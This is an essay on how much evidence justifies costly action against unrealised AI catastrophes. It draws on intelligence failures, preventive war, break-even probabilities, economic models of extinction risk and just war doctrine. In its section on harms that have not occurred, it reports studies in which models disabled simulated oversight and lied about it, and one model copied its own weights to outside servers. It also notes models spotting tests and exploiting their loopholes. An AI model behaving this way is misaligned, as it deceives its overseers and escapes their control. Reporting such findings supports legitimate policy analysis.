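# How much evidence justifies costly action against AI catastrophes that have not happened

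## The problem of acting before the harm

Governments and companies sometimes have to decide whether to accept large losses now to avert a catastrophe that may never come. In artificial intelligence (AI), the decision concerns frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. Some researchers think future models could slip out of human control or help a small group kill a very large number of people, and they ask governments to act before either happens. The actions under discussion range from compulsory safety tests to a moratorium (a legally enforced halt to a class of AI development) and, at the extreme, a military attack on the data centres where a rival state trains its models. A moratorium would delay any medical and economic gains from the halted models. An attack would probably kill people and could start a war.

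An action's evidence threshold is how strong the evidence of a future harm must be to justify that action. The threshold for making companies report accidents can differ from the threshold for an air strike on a foreign city.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is an action against a harm that would not have occurred, and a miss is a failure to act against one that then occurs. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) compare a miss and a false alarm by United States intelligence agencies. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq they wrongly judged that the country held weapons of mass destruction. Critics said the agencies had failed to connect the dots in the first case and had connected too many in the second.

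Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from noise, to explain how the two errors are linked. Suppose analysts score every suspected danger by the strength of the evidence. Real dangers score higher on average than harmless cases, but the two groups overlap. No rule can avoid error within the overlap, so the analysts can only choose which error they would rather make.

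The table uses an invented example with 100 real dangers and 100 harmless cases. The scores in the two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart. In the last row, better evidence increases that gap to 2.5 standard deviations.

| Rule for acting | Misses, out of 100 real dangers | False alarms, out of 100 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 50 | 7 |
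| Middle threshold | 23 | 23 |
| Low threshold | 7 | 50 |
| Middle threshold, better evidence | 11 | 11 |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one avoids 43 misses but adds 43 false alarms. In the table, only better evidence reduces both errors. Tetlock and Mellers describe agencies that lower their threshold after critics attack them for a miss and raise it again after the next false alarm, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

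The results look better with equal numbers of real and harmless cases than they would if real dangers were rare. If only 10 of 1,000 suspected dangers are real, the low threshold leads to action against about 9 real dangers and 495 harmless ones, and the high threshold to action against 5 real and 66 harmless. Most actions are then false alarms under either threshold. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) describes this tradeoff in policy, where measures that make a catastrophic surprise attack less likely generally make a needless war more likely.

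Waiting for proof sets a high threshold for action, and it has failed before. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, explains that a warning that waits for hard evidence usually comes too late to be useful, while a warning without it may persuade nobody. In 1973 Israel's planners counted on 48 hours of clear notice before any Egyptian attack. According to Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Israeli intelligence watched Egypt's airfields because Egyptian doctrine called for a war to open with a bombing campaign. Egypt had dropped that plan in favour of a ground crossing of the Suez Canal, and its yearly exercises had made troop movements near the canal look routine. Israel began a partial call-up of reserves only on the morning of the attack.

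Copple concludes that military plans should not depend on unmistakable warning. The cases only partly support this, because Copple chose wars that did come, so they cannot show how often similar signals led to nothing. Davis concedes that the CIA's analysts and their critics don't keep a tally of successful warnings either. Davis also points out a less visible harm of false alarms, which is that money and attention given to a threat that never appears are not available for one that does.

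### Preemptive and preventive action

The vocabulary for acting early comes from military thought. Preemption is action against an attack or harm that is about to happen. Prevention is action against a danger that may develop later; in war, it means attacking a state that is not about to attack. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the standard case of preemption. Its cases of prevention include Israel's raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. A state usually attacks preventively because it expects the balance of strength to shift in its enemy's favour.

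Preemption differs from prevention in that the threatened attack must be imminent, or about to happen, before force is used against it. International law generally accepts preemption as self-defence and rejects prevention. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 blurred the difference by using the word "preemptive" for action against threats that were still forming.

Preemptive and preventive strikes need different evidence. Before a preemptive strike, a state is mainly unsure about facts that already exist, such as the enemy's orders and the position of its forces, and better spying can reduce that doubt. Before a preventive strike, the enemy may not have decided whether to attack, so RAND treats the intelligence problem as mainly one of prediction. Its study finds the choice especially hard when a state would gain a large advantage by striking first but is far from sure that the enemy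 would ever attack.

In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, the strategist Gray (2007) calls preventive war "shooting on suspicion" and accepts that it involves more guesswork the more distant the danger is. Gray still defends it as an occasional option, arguing that a state facing weapons of mass destruction may act too late if it waits for hostile behaviour to confirm its suspicion, and that requiring perfect intelligence would rule out prevention in every case. Gray requires only that intelligence be "good enough", and an evidence threshold has to specify how good that is for a given action.

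Stern and Wiener apply the same distinction to regulation. They compare preemptive war to rules against well-established hazards, and preventive war to precautionary rules, which restrict a product or activity while its danger is still uncertain. Strong forms of precaution also shift the burden of proof. A chemical's maker must show that the chemical is safe, much as the American and British governments demanded in 2003 that Iraq show it had no forbidden weapons. Stern and Wiener note that it is hard to prove a negative of this kind.

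Cutting off an AI system that was already copying itself onto outside servers would be preemptive, while halting the training of models because their successors might one day do so would be preventive. The most costly AI proposals are preventive.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Many writers follow the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people can calculate the probabilities. A car insurer faces risk because it does not know which drivers will crash but knows roughly how many will. Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or even the possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. The boundary between risk and deep uncertainty is gradual, since nobody knows any probability perfectly.

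Disputes about AI catastrophe involve all of these disagreements. Specialists disagree about how a model could escape control and how likely that is. People who agreed on the probabilities could still disagree about how many years of delayed medical progress a given cut in extinction risk would be worth. In the invented example the bell curves were known in advance, but nobody has them for AI catastrophe because there is no series of past cases to draw them from.

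### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may adopt, and even entrench, measures that do not work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, provided guidance for the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

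A government can act too early by responding to a false alarm or by choosing a useless remedy for a real danger. Evidence that a threat is real therefore does not by itself justify any particular action against it.

Waiting does not reliably resolve the dilemma either. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Findings also become outdated quickly. Using work published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

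### Harms that have occurred and harms that have not

The dilemma is harder for some AI harms than for others, because some have already happened. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers use it in cyber operations. AI errors have led to medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses. Bengio and colleagues treat such harms as documented, though they find little systematic data on how common or severe the criminal uses are. The incidents of 2026 have added to the record.

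Two harms central to the argument for costly action have not occurred. One is catastrophic loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The other is mass-casualty misuse, in which someone uses AI to carry out an attack that kills very large numbers of people, for example with a biological weapon.

Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control: a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Laboratory studies have shown the first two in part. Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make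 up a trained model) to new servers. On the evidence available before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and that nobody could reliably determine whether such behaviour would lead to it. Some of the experts they cite consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others consider loss of control itself implausible.

In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. These results are a reason for concern, but they do not measure how large the danger is. It also remains hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining and handling the materials, would still hinder an attacker who had good instructions.

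Critics often call these two harms speculative. The word can mean that a harm has not occurred at the scale in question and that the case for it rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In that sense, it describes the kind of evidence, not the probability of the harm. All-out nuclear war is also speculative, and few governments treat it as negligible. The absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence against these two harms. If the danger depends on capabilities that models have not yet reached, the record so far would look much the same whether or not the danger was real.

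### Preventive war as the comparison

Preventive war is a useful precedent for acting against AI catastrophes before they happen because it combines the same difficulties. The danger is hidden and growing, whether it is a secret weapons programme or a model whose inner workings its developers poorly understand. The chance to act may pass, because a state that has finished its bomb is much harder to disarm and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. Few people can check the estimate of the danger, because the evidence sits in classified files or inside companies with commercial reasons to keep it private. If the estimate is wrong, the action has done great damage for nothing. The precedent is imperfect, because a hostile state has leaders whom others can deter or bargain with, whereas a dangerous model could come from a developer who means no harm. A moratorium,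 unlike a war, can also operate through a country's own laws and courts.

Just war doctrine, the tradition in philosophy and law about when force is permissible, sets tests that an action can fail even when its expected benefits are large. The eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, whom Stern and Wiener quote, held that a nation may act before it is attacked, but warned that one that acted on vague suspicion might become the aggressor.

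Studies of error in intelligence estimates show how capable people come to believe in threats that do not exist, such as Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and overlook real ones. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that no reorganisation of the agencies can prevent such failures, and attributes the major ones mainly to leaders' psychology rather than to analysts missing relevant data. If Betts is right, any evidence threshold has to allow for errors that better procedures will not remove.

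Decision theory under deep uncertainty studies how to choose when nobody can give a reliable probability. It includes formal decision rules. It also includes methods, some from RAND, for finding policies with acceptable results across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the best result in the future forecasters think most likely.

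## Specifying the harm and the action, and finding the break-even probability

Before judging whether evidence justifies an action, a decision-maker needs to write down the harm, the chain of events leading to it, the proposed action, and how the action would change that chain. Otherwise it is hard to tell what the evidence supports, because a fact that makes one danger more likely may be irrelevant to another.

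### One label for several dangers

The argument over Iraq in 2002 and 2003 concerned "weapons of mass destruction", a term that covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, which showed that it could make them. A nuclear bomb would have been far more destructive, but the evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme was much weaker. Because one term covered both, the good evidence for chemical weapons made the nuclear danger look better supported than it was. Stern and Wiener recall the British government's claim that Iraqi forces could deploy weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes. The intelligence behind that claim concerned battlefield munitions, which could not have reached Britain.

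"AI risk" is at least as broad, since it covers both mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) calls the danger from a superintelligent AI itself "more speculative" than the danger from people who misuse one. Researchers can partly test the risk of misuse, but the evidence for the risk of an AI takeover is still mostly indirect.

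Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that debates about AI safety lack clear definitions and rarely specify which use of AI they are about. They prefer the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, which he defined as the study of how a danger arises, how large it is, and how to reduce it. Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risk from AI as speculative, but tracing how a harm could come about is just as useful to people who take that risk seriously.

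### Writing down the causal chain

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out such a chain for AI takeover. It has four probabilities:

- p₁, that someone builds transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people;
- p₂, that this AI then takes over the main decisions in society;
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human survival from the start;
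- p₄, that its goals are good at first but people cannot correct them when they later prove harmful.

The probability of catastrophe is p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]. If, for illustration, the four values are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this probability is 11.2%. Research that halved p₃ would lower it by about a third, to 7.6%. A moratorium that halved p₁ would lower it by half, to 5.6%. Screening synthetic DNA orders would not lower it at all, although it might do a lot against an engineered virus.

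Growiec and Prettner also describe different ways an AI takeover could end in disaster. The AI might maximise consumption but neglect something people need, such as fresh water, or it might stop working after people had come to depend on it. Specifying the AI's goals better would help in the first case, and keeping essential services that people can run without it would help in the second. Both cases come under "loss of control", but a remedy for one could be useless for the other.

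### AI actions by cost

The table lists the main proposals roughly from least to most costly, though a short moratorium could cost less than a long research programme.

| Action | Main direct cost | Harm the action could do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and accident-reporting rules | Staff time | Leaked trade secrets |
| Compulsory tests and outside audits | Testers' pay, later releases | False confidence from weak tests |
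| Publicly funded safety research | Public money | Findings that also make models more capable |
| Pause by a single company | Lost revenue | Less careful rivals take the lead |
| Verified limits agreed between states | Inspections, monitoring equipment, slower AI progress | Exposure of military or commercial secrets |
| Moratorium on frontier development | Lost or delayed medical and economic gains | Secret development with fewer safeguards |
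| Military attack on data centres | Forces and munitions | Deaths, retaliation, wider war |

Direct spending on an action can be a small part of its total cost. Rodriguez and Cox, who outline a verified agreement between the United States and China, estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions. They consider verification feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. If the agreement slowed AI down, the lost benefits could be far larger than the cost of the hardware.

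### The break-even formula

Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, and L the loss if it occurs. The action removes a share r of that probability. It has a direct cost C and causes expected harm H, both in the same units as L.

Without the action, the expected loss is p·L. With it, the expected loss from the original danger falls to (1 − r)·p·L, but society also bears C and H. Acting is better when

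p·r·L > C + H.

Dividing both sides by r·L gives the break-even probability, at which acting and not acting have the same expected cost:

p* = (C + H) / (r·L).

Three invented cases show how it moves.

| L | r | C + H | Break-even probability p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

If an action costs 2% as much as the harm would and removes a fifth of the danger, it breaks even when the harm is 10% likely. If it removes only a fiftieth of the danger, it breaks even only when the harm is certain. An action that removes a fifth of the danger but costs only 0.1% as much as the harm breaks even at a probability of 0.5%.

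Effectiveness therefore matters as much as probability, since doubling r lowers the break-even probability as much as doubling L does. Public argument about AI concentrates on p, but two people who agree that catastrophe is 10% likely can still reasonably disagree about whether a single company should pause, because one expects rivals to pause too and the other expects them to race ahead. If the pause lets a more reckless developer take the lead, r is negative and no value of p can justify the pause.

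Break-even actions are usually responses to false alarms. Suppose a government takes 50 separate actions of the kind in the table's top row, each against a danger that is 10% likely. About 45 of the dangers would never have materialised, and the actions prevent one of the other five. The 50 actions cost 100 in total, which equals the loss they avert.

The break-even probability given by the formula and the decision-maker's starting estimate together determine how much evidence is needed. A government that starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) and needs to reach 10% (odds of 1 to 9) needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, meaning evidence 11 times as probable if the threat is real as if it is not. The same government needs no further evidence for the cheap action, because its 1% estimate is already above that action's 0.5% threshold.

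Evidence can inform p and r, but L and H also depend on what people value. Khlaaf and Myers West recount Starr's view that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. They object that AI companies and safety organisations now also decide how much risk is tolerable. The formula treats the choice as now or never, so it omits option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. It also assumes that a decision-maker should care only about expected cost.

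### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* describes a much simpler threshold. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard a briefing about a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had met al-Qaeda's leaders in Afghanistan. According to Time, Cheney said the country had to deal with a "low-probability, high-impact event" in a new way. In the PBS interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind quoted Cheney as adding that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind argued that the doctrine separated analysis from action and made mere suspicion the standard.

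Treating a 1% chance as a certainty means replacing p with 1. If the harm were certain, the action with L = 100, r = 0.2 and C + H = 2 would save 20 at a cost of 2. At the true probability of 1%, the expected saving is 0.2, so the government pays ten times what the protection is worth.

Cheney's reasoning includes a very large L, and it can give the right answer for measures that do little harm. A 1% chance that terrorists were acquiring a nuclear weapon easily justified questioning the scientists. But the doctrine leaves out r and H, so it offers no way to distinguish questioning the scientists from bombing Pakistan. Bombing might have had more than a 1% chance of letting Pakistan's own nuclear weapons fall into the wrong hands, and the doctrine would require Cheney to treat that as a certainty too.

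Stern and Wiener find the same gap in the US National Security Strategy of 2002, which held that a greater threat meant a greater "risk of inaction". Any measure against one risk can create others, and planning only for the worst case of the original threat ignores them. Stern and Wiener recommend comparing all the risks a measure would reduce with all those it would increase. The Bush administration did not follow the doctrine consistently, and Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the administration obviously did not treat every one-percent threat as certain.

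### When the stakes are enormous

If the harm is human extinction, L may be thousands of times larger than other losses, especially for someone who counts future generations. With r = 0.2 and C + H = 2, raising L from 100 to 1 million lowers the break-even probability, p*, from 10% to 0.001%. If L has no upper limit, p* falls towards zero, and almost any action with some chance of helping passes the break-even test.

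If an action has a probability q of causing a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent, H includes q·L and grows with L, so the break-even probability can never fall below q/r, however large L is. For example, if an attack has a 1% chance of starting a war that causes a loss as large as L, and r is 0.2, the danger must be at least 5% likely for the attack to break even.

Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In a dialogue the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying. But however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet on average.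 Most people think Pascal should keep the wallet. Critics of costly action against AI suspect they face a similar demand, with an unlimited loss making up for a lack of evidence.

A simple answer is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below about 1 in 10,000 as zero. That was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men did not worry about. Some modern philosophers defend the same idea with much lower cut-offs. Another answer is to put a ceiling on L, so that no outcome is bad enough to justify action at every probability, however small.

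Any particular cut-off looks arbitrary, and whether a risk exceeds it depends on how finely someone divides the danger. A risk of 1 in 1,000 exceeds Buffon's cut-off, but if an analyst splits it into 20 scenarios of 1 in 20,000 each, every scenario falls below the cut-off and the analyst ends up ignoring the whole risk. This could easily happen with AI, where writers list many separate ways for things to go wrong. Cut-offs also fail when many people use them. If 1,000 laboratories each ran an independent 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe and each ignored it, the combined risk would be nearly 5%.

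The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous gains has a troubling implication. Some theories require people to give up a sure good, however great, for a tiny chance of something vastly better. Others permit people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The rest imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

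Many people who worry about AI reply that they do not need to settle this, because the leading estimates of the risk are not tiny. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even a tenth of either figure is far above Buffon's cut-off. But an action's benefit depends on p·r, which can still be tiny when p is not. A law that removes a millionth of a 10% risk has only a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

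In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without appealing to unlimited stakes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports it. They object that the usual appeal to future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments cannot adopt as policy.

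By Jones's figures, US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and output per person is about $85,000 a year. Spending 1% of output for ten years would cost $8,500 per person. If the spending did no harm, the break-even probability would depend on how much of the danger it removed. It would be about 0.4% if the spending removed a fifth and about 4% if it removed a fiftieth, neither of which is close to zero.

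### Growth against extinction

Several economists have calculated break-even probabilities for a more drastic action, giving up advanced AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts with a simple case in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at six times a year's consumption. A 1% yearly risk is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue with AI. A 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so society should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

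The result also depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. Above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. With a 1% yearly risk and a risk aversion of 1, Jones's society runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if it survives. With a risk aversion of 2, it stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

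Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when AI is adopted. Society should adopt AI if that risk is below 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is the value of a future without AI and U₁ the value of a future in which AI goes well. This threshold is the break-even probability for a halt that works perfectly (r = 1), where the loss L is U₁ and the cost of halting is the forgone gain, U₁ − U₀.

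Growiec and Prettner make a similar comparison in the April 2026 version of their paper, with growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts years of life instead of consumption, for people now alive. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they could expect about 1,400 years, so launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where x is the risk that everyone dies.

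| Calculation | If AI goes well | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, risk aversion about 1 | 10% growth | 35% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1 | 30% growth | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5 | 30% growth | 0.28% |
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life left instead of 40 | 97% |
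| Bostrom | 60 years of life left instead of 40 | 33% |

These differences come from assumptions about how much better life with successful AI would be, not from evidence about AI's dangers. A break-even risk of 0.28% implies that an ordinary future is worth 99.72% as much as one with 30% growth forever, because people soon gain little from consuming more. Bostrom's 97% implies that an ordinary future is worth about 3% as much as one with successful AI. Jones explains that longer lives matter so much because they are measured in the same units as extinction risk and do not lose value as people get richer.

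Growiec and Prettner prefer the 0.28% case because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. They warn that nobody knows whether risk aversion measured from individuals' choices also describes how humanity should treat its own extinction. Even 0.28% is high by the standards of other industries. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, and 0.28% is 28 times that.

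Bostrom's rule has consequences that many people would reject. It would justify killing 97% of the population outright if the remaining 3% then lived for 1,400 years, because total years of life would rise slightly. Bostrom also deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation. Jones finds that the acceptable risk can depend heavily on how much weight the future gets. If AI brings growth but doesn't lower death rates, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate on the future falls to zero. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%.

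All the figures in the table compare adopting AI immediately with never adopting it. Few governments face that choice, and a temporary pause gives up much less than a permanent one. Houlden (*The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, 2024) adds economic growth from sources other than AI and a pause for safety work to Jones's model, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. Bostrom allows for safety progress during a delay and finds that the best delay is often a few years or less, but much longer when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

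About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Even if successful AI would have saved all of them, a one-year pause would break even on lives by cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a starting risk of 10%. The gains from AI may also come more slowly than growth models assume. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth stays slow until AI can do nearly every task in a production chain, whereas an attacker with AI can do great damage by breaking a single link. In that case, an early pause would give up less than the growth models imply.

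### How much to spend

Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and considers how much society should spend on making it safer. The paper starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones argues that people accept large costs to avoid risks of that size, but does not argue that 4% was the right amount.

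Jones's baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount falls to 5.9%. Counting one future generation in the baseline case raises it to 29.5%.

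Because nobody knows these values, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and the removable share of it from 0% to 100%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% of output in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US output at more than $310 billion a year. The percentages of simulations depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile.

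The best amount to spend was zero when the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case of Jones's approximation, the benefit of the first dollar spent is about three times its cost. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective, the benefit is smaller than the cost. Someone who is confident that AI is dangerous could therefore reasonably oppose the spending if they doubt that anyone knows how to make it safer.

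Growiec and Prettner reach higher figures. At a risk aversion of 1, they find that society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and at least 10% to avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction plus a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later. Both figures assume that the spending removes the danger completely. Jones's estimates are a better guide to an actual budget because they allow for spending that achieves little. However, his estimates leave out any harm done by the measures themselves, which is a fair simplification for research grants but not for a moratorium or an air strike.

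## Testing the action against just war doctrine

An action can pass the break-even test and still be wrong. Suppose a government estimates a 10% chance that a rival's weapons programme will kill 100,000 people, and an air raid that kills 1,000 of the rival's citizens would cut that chance to 8%. On average the raid saves 2,000 lives, twice as many as it takes. But it has only a 2% chance of preventing the catastrophe, so in 98 cases out of 100 the 1,000 people die and nobody is saved. They did not agree to bear that risk, and most of them have threatened no one.

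Just war doctrine handles such cases by requiring a war to pass every one of several separate tests.

### The tests

The usual list for the decision to go to war has five main tests:

- **Just cause.** The war must answer a grave wrong. In modern doctrine this is normally an armed attack on the state or on an ally.
- **Last resort.** No peaceful measure with a reasonable chance of dealing with the threat remains.
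- **Proportionality.** The harm the war does, including harm to enemy civilians, must not be out of proportion to the harm it averts.
- **Prospect of success.** The war must have a reasonable chance of achieving its aim.
- **Proper authority.** The decision must come from whoever has the legal right to take the state to war.

Proportionality resembles the term in the break-even formula for the harm an action does, and prospect of success resembles the term for the share of the danger it removes. Just cause and proper authority have no counterpart in the formula, and an action that fails either one can't make up for it by saving more lives in expectation.

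Preventive war has difficulty meeting the requirement of just cause because the enemy has not yet done the wrong that would justify a response. The requirement of last resort is also hard to apply, because a state that doesn't know when the attack will come can't tell which diplomatic effort is the last one it has time for.

### The rule on anticipation

The classic rule on striking first comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain. In 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into New York and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted that standard and argued that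 the raid met it.

The Caroline test allows preemption but not prevention. Although it does not mention probability, an attack that leaves no time to deliberate is usually one the defender can already see.

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against each other. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, those words exclude even preemption, but the United States and many other governments hold that the older right to meet an imminent attack survived the Charter. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, the philosopher Dipert (2006) goes further and argues that Article 51 does not clearly ban preventive war, because it is not worded as the only exception and its drafters left the point vague on purpose. This defence is weak, since the Charter's general prohibition covers whatever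 the Charter does not exempt. Dipert concedes that international law does not make preventive war clearly legal.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought the Caroline test was too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he proposed that a state may strike first against a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: an evident intention to do harm, active preparations that make the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk.

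Walzer's main example was the war of 1967. In May of that year Egypt moved its army into the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. President Nasser declared that if war came, Egypt's aim would be to destroy Israel. Israel called up reserves that its economy could not spare for long, and it attacked on 5 June. Walzer believed that Nasser would probably have been content to keep the straits closed without fighting. He still judged the Israeli strike legitimate, because Egypt had given Israel good reason for fear. So even the standard case of preemption depended on hostile acts that anyone could observe, but not on proof that the enemy had decided to attack.

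The US National Security Strategy of 2002 removed much of that requirement. It argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would not mass armies on a border before attacking, so governments had to adapt the idea of an imminent threat. The United States would act even when it did not know the time or place of the attack. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, describes two meanings lawyers now give "imminent". An attack is imminent in the temporal sense when it is on its way, and in the contextual sense when the defender has reached its last opportunity to avert it.

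The contextual sense makes the rule much looser. The last chance to stop a weapons programme may come years before any attack, when the enemy has not yet decided to launch one. Waiting becomes riskier as that chance runs out, but this is not evidence that the attack will come.

### Arguments against preventive war

In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban objects that every state could use a rule permitting preventive war. If one state may attack a rival because it fears the rival's growing strength, the rival may do the same, and has a better reason to because it can expect to be attacked. Luban fears that such a rule would make wars "frequent and too routine". He accepts a narrow exception for attacks on rogue states, which he defines by their militarism, violent ideology, record of aggression and growing capacity to do harm. Most states do not meet this definition, but each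 government decides for itself which of its enemies do.

Dipert tried to test the claim that a general permission for preventive attacks leads to more destruction. He ran computer simulations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to attack. The baseline players used tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, with some unprovoked attacks added. Preventive players also sometimes struck when the opponent was about to attack, and sometimes struck by mistake. Under certain settings, preventive strategies caused less total destruction to the two sides than similar strategies of pure retaliation. Total destruction rose once the rate of mistaken strikes went much above 10%.

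Dipert takes this to suggest that preventive war might be tolerable if governments were right about 90% of the time, but warns that the figure depends heavily on the game's payoffs. The simulations also leave out the main difficulty, which is that a government has to infer an opponent's coming moves. The program gave preventive players some information about them. If one in 100 suspected dangers is real, a government would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 890 for nine in ten of its preventive wars to be against real dangers. The earlier example of an action that broke even at 10% needed a ratio of 11. The simulations show that Luban's prediction does not hold under every assumption, but they give little reason to expect that real governments could be right that often.

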